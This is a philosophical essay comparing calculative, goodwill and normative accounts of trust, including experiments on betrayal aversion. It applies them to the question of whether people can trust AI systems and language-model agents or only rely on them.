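# Three accounts of trust, and whether AI can meet their conditions

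## How trust differs from reliance

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on. A parent trusts a babysitter with a child, a patient trusts a surgeon, and a traveller trusts a stranger's directions. Philosophers wrote little about trust itself until the 1980s. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier looked for a general account of which trust relationships are morally sound, but found only remarks on faith in God, on governments and on contracts. Much of the later debate responds to her article. Most philosophers now agree that trusting someone involves relying on them and something more, but they disagree about what else it involves.

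That disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust both AI systems and the organisations behind them. The philosopher Mark Ryan replied in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on such systems but cannot trust them. Whether he is right depends on what trust requires.

### A trusts B to do X

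People seldom trust one another with everything. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants during a holiday but not to look after a daughter. Philosophers therefore usually treat trust as a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X, where A is the trustor, B the trustee and X the task. For Baier, X is instead something A values, such as a child, A's health or a reputation, which A leaves in B's care. Some object to treating the three-place form as basic. An infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task, and hardly anyone would analyse loving a person as loving them for a particular purpose. But people mostly give machines tasks, so the form works well enough for discussing AI.

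To trust B to do X, A has to think B capable of X. Ryan imagines a friend who promises to climb Everest with him. Ryan may believe the friend means to keep the promise and still be unable to trust him to reach the summit, because the friend is nowhere near fit enough. Competence can also be moral. A confidant, for example, needs some grasp of what honesty or kindness requires.

A must also accept some exposure to loss. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, gives the examples of leaving a closed diary on a desk where one's partner will see it and not asking for a second quote when a mechanic says the car needs a lot of work. Locking the diary away would be safer, but it would replace trust with a precaution. Checking up on the trustee has a similar effect. If A trusts B to drive straight home but then secretly follows B the whole way, it is hard to say that A still trusts B. Some safeguards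 leave trust intact, though. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance has not stopped trusting the teenager. Nobody has established exactly how much checking is compatible with trust, so it is unclear how closely someone can monitor a machine and still trust it.

The trustee has some discretion. Baier argues that this is true even of a child whom a parent sends to post a letter, who seems to have nothing to decide. She points out that on Inauguration Day in Washington, the authorities sealed the mailboxes. If that happens, the parent trusts the child to do the sensible thing and bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. Discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. And because surgeons and plumbers must judge for themselves what needs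 doing, they can pass off carelessness or malice as an honest mistake. Baier thinks this danger is particular to trust and inseparable from its benefit. In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) contrasts this kind of trust with "mechanical dependability", which one might find in a well-programmed robot. A man who has given his bank a standing order to send someone the same birthday flowers every year will not miss the birthday, but one could only say sarcastically that one trusts him to remember it.

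### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the trustor's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. Either can exist without the other, since people sometimes trust swindlers and suspect honest people. The question "can we trust it?" can therefore mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust that is plausible, meaning that the conditions for trusting exist at all, from trust that is justified, for example by good evidence, and from trust that is well-grounded, meaning that the trustee is trustworthy. Parents who hire a babysitter with excellent references have justified trust even if the babysitter turns out to be a thief. If they instead pick a name at random and happen to get an honest babysitter, their trust is well-grounded but not justified.

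Ryan objects that AI is the wrong sort of thing to trust. If so, no evidence of a machine's accuracy could make trust in it well placed, although the same evidence might make it entirely sensible to rely on it. Citing the machine's error rate therefore doesn't answer the objection, unless trust is just a judgement about accuracy.

### Planning on something happening

Many writers on trust adopt the philosopher Richard Holton's account of reliance. In his view, to rely on something happening is to plan on its happening, to "work around the supposition that it will". A person can do this without believing that it will happen. A walker, for example, may have doubts about a footbridge and still plan a route across it. We also rely on things other than people, such as chairs, alarm clocks, the weather, and other people's habits and fears.

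People can also be forced to rely on others. Baier describes a town where someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers who no longer trust those around them may still rely on the shop because they have nowhere else to buy food, and perhaps on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Faulkner takes this to show how reliance differs from trust. People can rely on someone willingly or unwillingly, but to trust someone is to be willing to depend on them, out of an optimistic view of them and their motives.

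It is puzzling how trust could involve reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* traces the puzzle to the different reasons each responds to. We rely on things for practical reasons. A climber with only one rope has an excellent reason to rely on it, whatever she thinks of its condition. Trust does not seem to respond to practical reasons in this way. Baier observes that most adults cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will, and that without some cause to trust, the proper response is to ask for one. Trust may still involve reliance, but needing someone's help is not enough to make us trust them.

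### The betrayal test

Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by the response that fits when things go wrong. If a trustee fails us, we may have been betrayed, or at least let down, whereas we can only be disappointed when something we merely relied on fails. She gives the example of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. Faulkner tells the more familiar version, in which the neighbours count on Kant to walk past the window at eight in the morning. He adds the political theorist Russell Hardin's explanation that this would be trust only if Kant took his walk with the neighbours' interests at heart, which he did not do and they did not suppose he did.

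Kant's neighbours relied on him without trusting him, even though he was a person who could make and keep promises, wish them well, and answer for what he did. His record was close to perfect, and they arranged their mornings around it. The distinction between trust and reliance is therefore not simply one between people and objects, and a trustee's being *able* to care or to promise does not settle whether anyone is trusting it on a given occasion.

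The test concerns which response is appropriate. People's actual feelings are a poor guide to that, since plenty of people get angry at printers. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shelf gives way under a vase. The owner may well be upset, but it would be a mistake to feel betrayed by the shelf. Some philosophers doubt that the matter is so simple. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes another form of trust, in which we stop asking whether a thing will do its job. A climber can trust a rope in this way, and an office worker can trust an online calendar. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) links this unquestioning trust to betrayal. We can feel betrayed when we lose control of our hands or our memory fails, and the essay suggests that we feel the same about objects we have made part of our thinking.

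A defender of Baier can accept that people have these feelings but deny that they are fitting, since failing hands have wronged nobody. I think this reply works only with an independent account of when it is fitting to feel betrayed, and the test by itself does not supply one.

A trustee who fails through bad luck alone has not betrayed anyone, so the claim must be that trust can be betrayed, not that every failure is a betrayal.

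Therapeutic trust may be an exception even to that. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house, believing that the teenager may well abuse their trust but hoping that the responsibility will make the teenager more responsible. If they return to find the house a wreck, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, they are arguably more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed, because they half expected it. Yet they still expected good behaviour *of* the teenager, which is a normative expectation, even though they lacked a confident predictive expectation *that* the teenager would behave. If betrayal depends on the normative kind, the parents may have every right to feel betrayed, and therapeutic trust is not an exception.

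### Rival accounts of the extra factor

Hawley's name for whatever turns reliance into trust is the "extra factor". Philosophers have offered three main kinds of answer to what it is:

- On the calculative account, trust is a judgement that relying on someone is a good enough bet. In its plainest form this amounts to denying that there is an extra factor.
- On the goodwill account, which Baier began, to trust is to rely on the trustee's goodwill towards one.
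- On the normative account, to trust is to hold the trustee to what it is committed or obliged to do. Hawley's own theory, which turns on commitments, belongs here.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "trust" means. In earlier work, Faulkner accepted two senses of the word. Predictive trust is reliance together with a belief that the trustee will come through. Affective trust adds the expectation that the trustee ought to come through, and only this kind can be betrayed. Anyone who accepts both senses can say that people trust machines predictively, and the remaining dispute is about affective trust.

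Other philosophers reject the search for an extra factor. Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, calls the dominant view "Reliance Plus" and argues that it leaves no room for being unsure of someone, a state between trust and distrust. On that view, trust is relying on a person who could betray us, and distrust is declining to rely on such a person. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non‑Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, explains trust in terms of commitment without requiring reliance. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, treats trust as a primitive stance that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. On her account, people take this stance towards their senses and surroundings as well as towards one another. On a view like hers, an object's lack of goodwill and commitments would not by itself rule out trusting it.

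Even those who accept the search for what separates trust from reliance classify the answers differently. Ryan divides them into rational, affective and normative accounts, which is similar to the list above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies them by the role they give the trustee's motive. Risk-assessment theories require only that the trustee have some motive, motives-based theories require a particular kind of motive, and non-motives-based theories focus on the trustor's stance or on what the trustor may expect of the trustee. The categories in the two schemes do not correspond exactly. For example, the philosopher Zac Cogley holds that to trust someone is to believe that they owe you goodwill. Ryan cites him in explaining the normative account, while the encyclopedia counts his theory as motives-based.

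Hardin is even harder to classify. He holds that a trustee takes the trustor's interests into account because the trustee wants the relationship to continue. The encyclopedia cites him for the risk-assessment view, then presents this theory as motives-based, with self-interest as the motive. Ryan does not assign him to a family. By Ryan's definitions, he fits best under the rational account, since the trustor works out where the trustee's interest lies. The fit is awkward, though, because Hardin's theory depends on the trustee's motive, which Ryan's rational account leaves out.

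### The machines in question

Ryan wrote in 2020 about narrow AI, meaning systems that developers build for a limited task, such as predicting the onset of a disease or flagging a fraudulent insurance claim. Such a classifier takes in a record and returns a label or a score, and it has essentially no discretion. Language-model agents have more. They are built on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. At that stage it will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, by giving it example conversations to imitate, having people or other models compare its answers, and adjusting the network to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some also write principles for the assistant and grade its answers against them. To turn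 the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and often train it further on tasks that take many steps. A user can then ask it to plan a trip and book the hotels, and leave it to settle the details, which is much nearer to the discretion that Baier had in mind. The agent may write that it is glad to help and will stay within the budget, words that would ordinarily express goodwill and make a commitment if they came from a person.

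## Trust as a calculation of risk and interest

People often have to decide whether to depend on someone without knowing how that person will behave. On the calculative account, trusting someone means judging that this risk is worth taking. Many economists and sociologists like this account because it lets them study trust with the same tools they use for any other decision under uncertainty.

### Trust as a probability

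The sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988), in *Can we trust trust*, defined trust as a level of subjective probability. It is the trustor's estimate, made before the trustor can check, of how likely someone is to perform an action that affects what the trustor should do. The probability is subjective because it measures the trustor's confidence, which may be badly mistaken. It runs from complete distrust at 0 to complete trust at 1. People who are unsure fall in the middle, so the definition includes the state that Kirton says the dominant view leaves out.

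Gambetta's definition doesn't specify why the trustee would perform the action. Faulkner lists four motives for cooperating, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams: fear of sanctions, self-interest in the particular case, a belief in the value of cooperation, and a liking for friendly relations. Under Gambetta's definition, any of these can be a basis for trust, as long as the trustor thinks it is strong enough.

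### When the odds are good enough

An estimate of someone's behaviour doesn't settle whether to depend on them, because that also turns on the stakes. The sociologist James Coleman dealt with the stakes in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Let p be the chance that the trustee performs, G what the trustor gains in that case, and L what the trustor loses otherwise, both measured against not trusting at all. Trusting brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when

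pG − (1 − p)L > 0.

Moving the loss to the other side gives pG > (1 − p)L. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G then gives Coleman's condition:

p/(1 − p) > L/G.

In words, the odds that the trustee performs must be better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

Suppose a stranger online offers a concert ticket for £80, payable in advance, and the ticket is worth £100 to the buyer. She stands to gain £20 or lose £80, so L/G is 4. She needs odds better than four to one, so p must exceed 0.8. If p is 0.9, she gains £10 on average, and if p is 0.7, she loses £10. If she puts p at 0.75, she should decline, even though she thinks the seller is probably honest. But if the seller will take £20 now and £60 on delivery, L falls to 20 and any p above 0.5 is enough.

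Gambetta and Coleman use "trust" for different things. The buyer's estimate of the seller is 0.75 under both payment plans, so by Gambetta's definition she trusts him equally in both. Coleman treats placing trust as a decision, and the buyer places it only under the second plan.

People respond to the stakes roughly in line with the condition. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) reports an earlier experiment in which Snijders and Keren varied the payoffs and found that the ratio of possible loss to possible gain strongly affected whether people trusted. People are worse at estimating p. In the experiments described in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, trustors concentrated on what they themselves might win or lose, and often decided without looking up how much the trustee stood to gain by cheating. A defender of Coleman can reply that his condition defines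 when trusting is rational, whether or not people reason that way.

### Hardin's encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin's theory explains why the trustee will perform, which Gambetta left open. For example, a customer brings her car to the same mechanic every year. The mechanic wants to keep her business, and she will go elsewhere if she finds that he has cheated her. He therefore has a selfish reason to give weight to her interest in a safe car at a fair price. In Hardin's term, his interest "encapsulates" hers. The customer can see that he wants to keep her business, so she expects honest work, and her trust consists in that expectation.

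This is more than a prediction. An oncoming driver will almost certainly keep to his own side of the road, but he does so to save his own life and would do the same if the other car were empty. His interests happen to coincide with the other driver's, but he doesn't take the other driver's interests into account. Kant's neighbours were in a similar position to the other driver, which is why Hardin can deny that they trusted Kant, while Gambetta's definition seems to imply that they did.

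Knowing why someone behaves well also helps the trustor see when the good behaviour may stop. A mechanic might do honest work for ten years because he wants to keep his customers. A customer who understands this will get a second quote on her last repair when he announces his retirement, although his record alone would give her no particular cause for concern.

### The trust game and repeated play

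Economists study these incentives with the trust game. In the version Faulkner describes, an investor has £100 and may keep it or send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter quadruples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends everything and the trustee splits the £400 evenly, both finish with £200. But a trustee who cares only about money and will never meet the investor again keeps all £400. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, and both miss a profitable exchange.

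Repeating the game changes the trustee's calculation. Suppose that after each round there is a chance d of another, and that the investor will never send money again after being cheated. A trustee who cheats gets £400 once. One who always splits the money gets £200 now, £200 with probability d, £200 with probability d², and so on, for an expected total of £200/(1 − d). This is more than £400 if d is above one half, so even a purely selfish trustee does better by honouring trust when the two are more likely than not to meet again. The mechanic has the same incentive to be honest with his regular customer.

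The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. The trustee has nothing to lose by cheating in that round, so the investor will send nothing. Good behaviour in the round before therefore cannot earn the trustee anything, so the trustee will cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hardin's theory has the same limit. It explains trust between people who expect to keep dealing with each other, but people also trust strangers, for example when they ask for directions in a city they will never revisit.

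Sanctions or a reputation among third parties can protect such one-off dealings. The philosopher David Gauthier thinks adding them misses the point, which is to explain how cooperation can be rational just because both sides benefit. He argues that people do better overall if they are disposed to keep fair bargains with others like them, since known cheats get fewer offers. Faulkner replies that this works only if honest people can spot cheats or if cheats are rare, and an investor who knows nothing about the trustee cannot assume either.

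Philip Pettit, another philosopher, looks for the answer in the trustee's wish to be well thought of. Trusting someone signals a good opinion of them, and most people want to keep that good opinion, so being trusted can give them a reason to honour the trust. Faulkner accepts that this reason is real, but points out that it may be weaker than the trustee's wish for the money, and an ignorant investor can't tell which is stronger.

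### Good behaviour for bad reasons

Critics of Hardin also argue that the wish to keep a relationship going can be the wrong kind of motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. He wants the relationship to last and serves enough of their interests to ensure it does, so he appears to count as trustworthy on Hardin's theory. But the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

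Hardin's defenders can answer that trust concerns particular tasks. The women can trust the employer to pay them on time and promote them fairly, because he has an interest in doing both. They can't trust him to respect them, because he ignores their interest in not being objectified and can do so without losing them. This answer only partly meets the objection. On learning the truth, the women might well say that they had been wrong to trust him even about promotions, although every promotion had been fair. If they are right, trustworthiness depends on why a person behaves well, and wanting to keep a relationship going isn't enough to guarantee it.

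### Whether calculated reliance is trust at all

Karen Jones, the philosopher who named "risk-assessment views", objects that they don't distinguish trust from mere reliance. A probability, a possible gain and a possible loss can describe relying on a ladder as well as trusting a friend. Some defenders of the calculative account would agree that the judgement is the same in both cases, and say the difference is that a friend makes choices and a ladder doesn't. They would then have to explain why failed trust can be a betrayal. They might say that people feel betrayed when someone breaks a rule in a way that harms them, whatever they had predicted. That is a possible answer, but it depends on what people owe one another, which Coleman's condition doesn't include.

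The economist Oliver Williamson drew a different conclusion from the same observation. In a 1993 article, he argued that when firms weigh risks and safeguards before dealing with one another, saying that they trust each other adds nothing and can mislead. He reserved the word for close personal relations in which people largely stop calculating. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, list Williamson with Coleman and Hardin as someone who reduces trust to risk-taking. That fits his explanation of commerce, but he denied that such calculated risk-taking should be called trust.

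Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, supports Williamson's conclusion from the trustee's side. He describes a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950) in which the principal of a reform school gives Pedro, a boy from a street gang, a 50-peso note and sends him on an errand. Nothing prevents Pedro from running off with the money. But Pedro takes the trust seriously, and when a former gang member robs him outside the gates, he is too ashamed to return. Hertzberg argues that if Pedro had thought the principal was merely calculating the odds of his return, he would have felt less bound and might have enjoyed outsmarting him. Hertzberg holds that the more a relation rests on calculation, the less it is one of trust. He quotes the philosopher Lawrence Becker's remark that cognitive accounts of trust "appear to eliminate what they say they describe".

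A calculating principal could reply that Pedro's sense of obligation belongs in the estimate of p because it makes him more likely to come back, but this works only as long as Pedro doesn't know about the calculation. Pettit's argument has the same problem. If a trustee learns that the trustor never had a good opinion of him and was only counting on his vanity, he has no good opinion to protect.

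### Trust that departs from the record

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out that people sometimes go on trusting someone who has let them down, and refuse to trust someone who never has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Judith Baker's example of a person who trusts a friend despite evidence that the friend is guilty. It also cites an earlier remark by Faulkner that trust can show "a wilful insensitivity to the evidence". If trust were just an estimate of probability, the person in Baker's example would be making a mistake, but many people would call that trust loyalty.

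Part of this is easy to explain on the calculative account, because a record is only one kind of evidence. A bookkeeper may have been honest for twenty years without ever handling enough money to be worth stealing, so a new employer who gives him access to millions has reason for caution. A friend may know things about the accused's character that the police do not. These cases show only that a sensible estimate of p draws on more than past performance.

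Therapeutic trust is harder to explain. Pedro's principal handed over the money despite having strong reason to expect that it would not arrive. In Coleman's terms, this may still have been a reasonable decision, since being treated as trustworthy might benefit the boy whether or not the money arrived. If B is the value of that benefit, the principal should go ahead when pG − (1 − p)L + B > 0, so a large enough B can justify trusting even when p is very low. Gambetta cannot give this explanation, because he equates a low p with a low level of trust. The case therefore counts against equating trust with the estimate of p, but not against Coleman's treatment of trust as a decision.

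### Betrayal aversion

If trusting a person were only a bet, people should accept the same odds from a person as from a lottery with the same payoffs. Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested this with 145 students in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each decision-maker could take $10 for certain or gamble on getting either $15 or $8. In the trust game, an anonymous partner decided the result, either honouring the decision-maker's trust, which gave them $15 each, or betraying it, which left the decision-maker with $8 and the partner with $22. A second version kept both people's payoffs but decided the result by a draw from an urn. A third used an urn and had no partner. The gamble risked $2 to gain $5, so by Coleman's condition it was worth taking if the chance of getting $15 was above about 0.285.

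The experimenters asked each decision-maker for the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would gamble. If the real chance was at least that high, the gamble went ahead, and otherwise the decision-maker received $10. In theory nobody could gain by giving a false answer, because the answer decided only whether the gamble went ahead and had no effect on the real chance. In the trust game, 9 of the 31 partners chose to honour trust, so the real chance was 29%, and the experimenters filled the urn to match.

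On average, people demanded a chance of 0.37 when an urn determined only their own payoff and 0.32 when it also determined a partner's, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the partner made the choice, they demanded 0.54. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this increase to betrayal aversion, meaning that being let down by a person hurts more than losing to an urn. If people value each dollar equally, a demand of 0.54 implies that they valued ending up with $8 through betrayal at only a little over $4.

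They also considered that people might dislike giving up control, judging a stranger's character, or depending on someone's kindness, and their data could not rule out these explanations. They preferred betrayal aversion because employers in other experiments had paid to punish workers who shirked after receiving a generous wage, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

The result counts against the view that people who trust consider only the money and the odds. A defender of Coleman's condition can still account for it by including the pain of betrayal in L, since a larger L requires a higher p. But the defender must then explain why losing the same amount of money hurts more when a person causes the loss. The answer presumably involves what the partner owed the decision-maker, or what the betrayal revealed about the partner's attitude. So the condition may correctly describe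 when people decide to trust but leave out what makes trusting a person different from betting on an urn.

Later studies conflict on whether betrayal aversion exists. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) extended the experiment to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, for a total of 833 people including the original Americans. On average, people demanded a chance of a good outcome 15 percentage points higher when it depended on another person than when it depended on a draw from an urn. The gap was 25 points in Oman and 22 in the United States, but only 9 in China and 8 in Brazil, where it was not statistically significant.

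Fetchenhauer and Dunning found the opposite when they asked a more direct question. They gave students at Cornell University $5, which the students could keep or hand to a partner who would return either $10 or nothing, and told them the odds. When the chance of getting $10 back was 46%, students who handed over the money would lose 40 cents on average. Only 28.6% of students took a lottery on those terms, but 54.3% trusted the partner. When the chance was 80%, 77.5% took the lottery and 70.0% trusted the partner. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people dislike the prospect of betrayal and will avoid it if they can set their terms in advance, but once they face a particular person, they dislike signalling distrust even more. In another experiment, over 60% of people trusted a partner already assigned to them, but only about 35% did so when they would get a partner only if they chose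 to trust. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, ran two larger studies with 841 participants. They again found no betrayal aversion and a greater willingness to risk money on people than on lotteries.

Asking people for the minimum chance they would accept may itself be part of the problem. According to *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, people accept a lower chance when their prospects are worse, although in theory their prospects should not affect the answer. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that the answers also reflect how people feel about unknown probabilities. They had 248 students in Rotterdam bet on a marked card, on which snack a partner would choose, or on how a partner would behave in a trust game. The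 students were no more averse to uncertainty about the trust game than about the snack. But they could also win by betting that the partner would be selfish, so these bets may not have captured the pain of being betrayed.

Two studies with other designs do find betrayal aversion. *What you don't know won't hurt you* reports a substantial effect in an experiment that varied how players' uncertainty about their partners was resolved. Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, found that people took fewer risks when a partner might take half their stake than when they might lose the same amount by chance. They also felt worse after a betrayal than after an ordinary loss, and better after successful cooperation than after an ordinary win. However, no partner profited from the loss in the chance version, so people may have been reluctant partly because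 they disliked someone else gaining at their expense. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's second version controlled for that.

It is therefore uncertain whether people generally demand better odds from a person than from chance. But in many of these experiments people either demanded better odds from a person or accepted worse ones, which is evidence against calculation in money alone. *Decomposing Trust* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues, 2023) compared a trust game with versions that removed one or more of the possible influences on trust, and found that beliefs about whether the partner would reciprocate were a key driver. Betrayal aversion, attitudes to risk and concern for the other person's payoff made a difference only among people who were already fairly optimistic.

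## Trust as reliance on goodwill

The women who work for the sexist employer would stop trusting him if they learned why he treats them fairly. Baier's theory that trust is reliance on goodwill explains why his motive should matter to them. Goodwill means, roughly, that the trustee cares about the trustor or about what the trustor has entrusted to them.

### Fear, habit and profit

People can be predictable without bearing anyone goodwill. We can count on someone's habits, their fear or anger, or a motive that has nothing to do with us. Blackmailers, advertisers and comedians all depend on how other people will react. A blackmailer may predict his victim's fear accurately, but he doesn't need the victim to care what happens to him, and Baier denies that this is trust.

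People often trust someone while also relying on him in other ways. In the town with the poisoned food, customers may rely on the shopkeeper to guard his shelves because another poisoning would ruin his profits. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while this costs him nothing. Anyone who relies on another person's goodwill is exposed to its limits, and the shopkeeper's goodwill may not extend far.

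Baier's most detailed example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. He may suspect that she would like to turn them against his values, and that she holds back partly because she fears poverty and losing the children. He still trusts her as long as she also has some sympathy for his aims. If he decides that only fear keeps her dutiful, he is relying on a threat, and he would be wise to leave her almost no discretion, because she could use it to work against him unseen. Goodwill, unlike fear, would also restrain her where he can't check. A defender of the calculative account could accept all of this and treat goodwill as evidence that someone will behave well when nobody is watching.

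Baier also offers a test of whether a trust relationship is morally sound. It is unsound to the extent that either person relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other learned of this reliance. A wife who discovers that her husband is counting on her fear has a reason to look for ways to evade him. Love, concern for a shared child and professional pride usually survive the discovery, and may grow stronger. Pettit's trustee is in the same position as the wife when he learns that the trustor was counting only on his vanity.

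Baier thinks a contract can't replace goodwill either. When a plumber from the drainage authority clears her drains, she takes it for granted that he won't plant explosives in the basement. If he did, nobody would call the wrong a breach of contract. Even trust in a promise depends on the other person's judgement and care. She imagines a friend who keeps his promise to help her move house, although his mother has suddenly fallen ill and he has left her to look after herself. Baier would accept no more promises from him.

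### How goodwill explains betrayal

As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. The trustor gives someone an opportunity to do harm and shows confidence that they won't take it. If they do harm her, or don't bother to prevent a harm they easily could have, she learns that they care less about her than she thought. Kant's neighbours would not have learned this about him if he had overslept, because they had never counted on his caring about them. The definition also fits failures through bad luck, since a babysitter who arrives late because her bus broke down may care about the child as much as ever.

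The goodwill account explains why a breach of trust hurts, but it may not explain why a breach is a wrong. Suppose a man drives a colleague to work every day out of kindness, then one morning decides not to because he doesn't feel like it. He has shown less goodwill than she expected, but he may never have owed her a lift. If betrayal is a wrong, an account of it needs to include what the trustee owes the trustor as well as what the trustor expects.

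### Jones's account

Karen Jones developed Baier's idea in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). In her definition, which Cogley quotes in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, the trustor is optimistic that the other person's goodwill and competence will cover the dealings between them. The trustor also expects the other person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her".

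Jones includes competence because well-meaning people can be incompetent, and she remarks that the incompetent deserve our trust almost as little as the malicious do. The second part doesn't require the trusted person to put the trustor's dependence first every time. A friend who has agreed to collect someone from the airport may have to take her own child to hospital instead. But Jones says that if the trustor thought the friend would reliably put other things first, he would not trust her. The second part also makes trust more personal than an expectation of general kindness. As Cogley explains it, the trustor expects the other person to respond to the fact that *she* is counting on them, not just to act from benevolence towards everybody.

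Jones's view, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that only things with wills can have goodwill, so people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". By artificial agents she means things like firms and government bodies, which Baier also includes among the things people can trust. Whether a machine could have goodwill is a separate question.

### Two senses of "affective"

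"Affective" means having to do with feeling or emotion, and in Jones's title it describes the trustor's attitude. The optimism in her account affects how a person interprets evidence, much as an emotion does. Someone who resents a neighbour sees a manipulative exploiter and takes little notice of evidence to the contrary. Trust biases people in the other direction, as when Othello trusts Iago and so misses signs of danger that are obvious to anyone less biased in Iago's favour. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones as saying that such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". A trusting person whose friend is an hour late assumes that the traffic was bad, while a suspicious person concludes that she has no regard for his feelings.

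Jones's account doesn't require the trustee to have a particular emotion, although the word "affective" could also be taken to suggest that it does. It requires the trustor to expect goodwill, which in 1996 Jones allowed to consist in benevolence or conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. A bookkeeper who feels little for her clients but is conscientious about their accounts could have it. Anyone who thinks that a trustee must have feelings therefore needs a separate argument that goodwill requires them. Faulkner uses "affective" differently, for trust that includes a normative expectation.

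Cogley's revision of Jones shows that the trustor's attitude and the trustee's motive are separate. He replaces the optimism in her account with belief, but the trustor still has to expect the trustee to have goodwill and competence, and to respond favourably to being counted on. He argues that a belief can bias people as much as an emotion can. In the halo effect, for example, people who find someone physically attractive tend to think that person is kind too. Othello's trust in Iago may likewise have been simply a belief that Iago was his friend.

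Cogley also thinks optimism is too weak. He discusses Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband John, a candidate for the US presidency, had an affair. Suppose she decides not to check up on him when he travels, because worrying would make it harder to put on a brave face for the children. She hopes he will be faithful but doesn't really believe it. Cogley says she is taking a gamble and doesn't trust him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which someone who is wishfully optimistic about being repaid lends £100 to a relative who never repays debts.

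Therapeutic trust counts against Cogley's version, since the parents who leave their teenager in charge of the house don't believe that all will go well. He could reply that they have only *entrusted* the house to the teenager, which people can do for many reasons. But this dispute is only about the trustor's state of mind, so its outcome doesn't change the requirements on the trustee.

### The confidence trickster

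Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster can rely on someone's goodwill without trusting them. The trickster might count on a woman to give him money because she is kind. If trust were simply reliance on goodwill, he would be trusting her.

Cogley points out that Jones's second condition doesn't exclude a swindler like Bernie Madoff, who paid his earlier investors with money from later ones. In Cogley's example, Madoff tells a woman that he has raised almost all the capital for a wonderful deal, but that it will fall through without her. He expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, and he may well be right. He satisfies Jones's whole definition, yet it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed if she turned him down.

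To find what is missing, Cogley looks at betrayal. Betrayal and disappointment can both take the form of anger, sadness or disgust, so the difference must lie in what the feeling is about. He argues that people feel betrayed over the breach of an important relationship. Friends, partners and parents owe one another goodwill, which is why a person can answer a friend's slight by asking, "Aren't we friends?" On his account, a person who trusts someone holds two beliefs. The first is that the other will act with goodwill and competence because she will be moved by being counted on. The second is that she owes this goodwill because of their relationship. Madoff has the first belief but lacks the second, since he knows his friendship is a pretence.

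The second belief need not be true. A man who cheats on his partner may still think she owes him fidelity, and Cogley says he trusts her, though unreasonably. By the same reasoning, a swindler vain enough to think his victims owed him their help would trust them. That may be right, since he would feel betrayed if they refused.

Cogley's solution makes trust rarer than it seems. People say they trust their drycleaner, who is not usually a friend. Cogley replies that a customer whose new shirt comes back torn is normally angry and disappointed but doesn't feel betrayed, so hers isn't the kind of trust Cogley means to explain. If she does feel betrayed, she probably thinks of the drycleaner as more than a business contact, perhaps because they have confided in each other for years. This reply is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily call trust. Cogley also grants that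 the customer has a normative expectation of the drycleaner, based on his role. Someone who holds a normative account would say that trust requires only this expectation and her reliance on him.

### When goodwill is not enough

People sometimes resent being trusted. Suppose a man trusts a woman he met last week to look after his dog for a month, and she resents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people in such cases object to being counted on. She can hardly object to his high opinion of her kindness, so an account that mentions only optimism about goodwill can't explain her resentment. Jones's second condition explains it, because the man expects the woman to treat his dependence on her as a reason to act, and she never agreed to that.

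But the condition seems to exclude some of Baier's cases. The woman can be moved by the thought that the man is counting on her only if she has that thought. Baier thinks people can trust others who don't know they are being trusted, as when a passenger falls asleep on a train among strangers. Jones could require only that the strangers *would* be moved if they noticed, but that is weaker than her definition.

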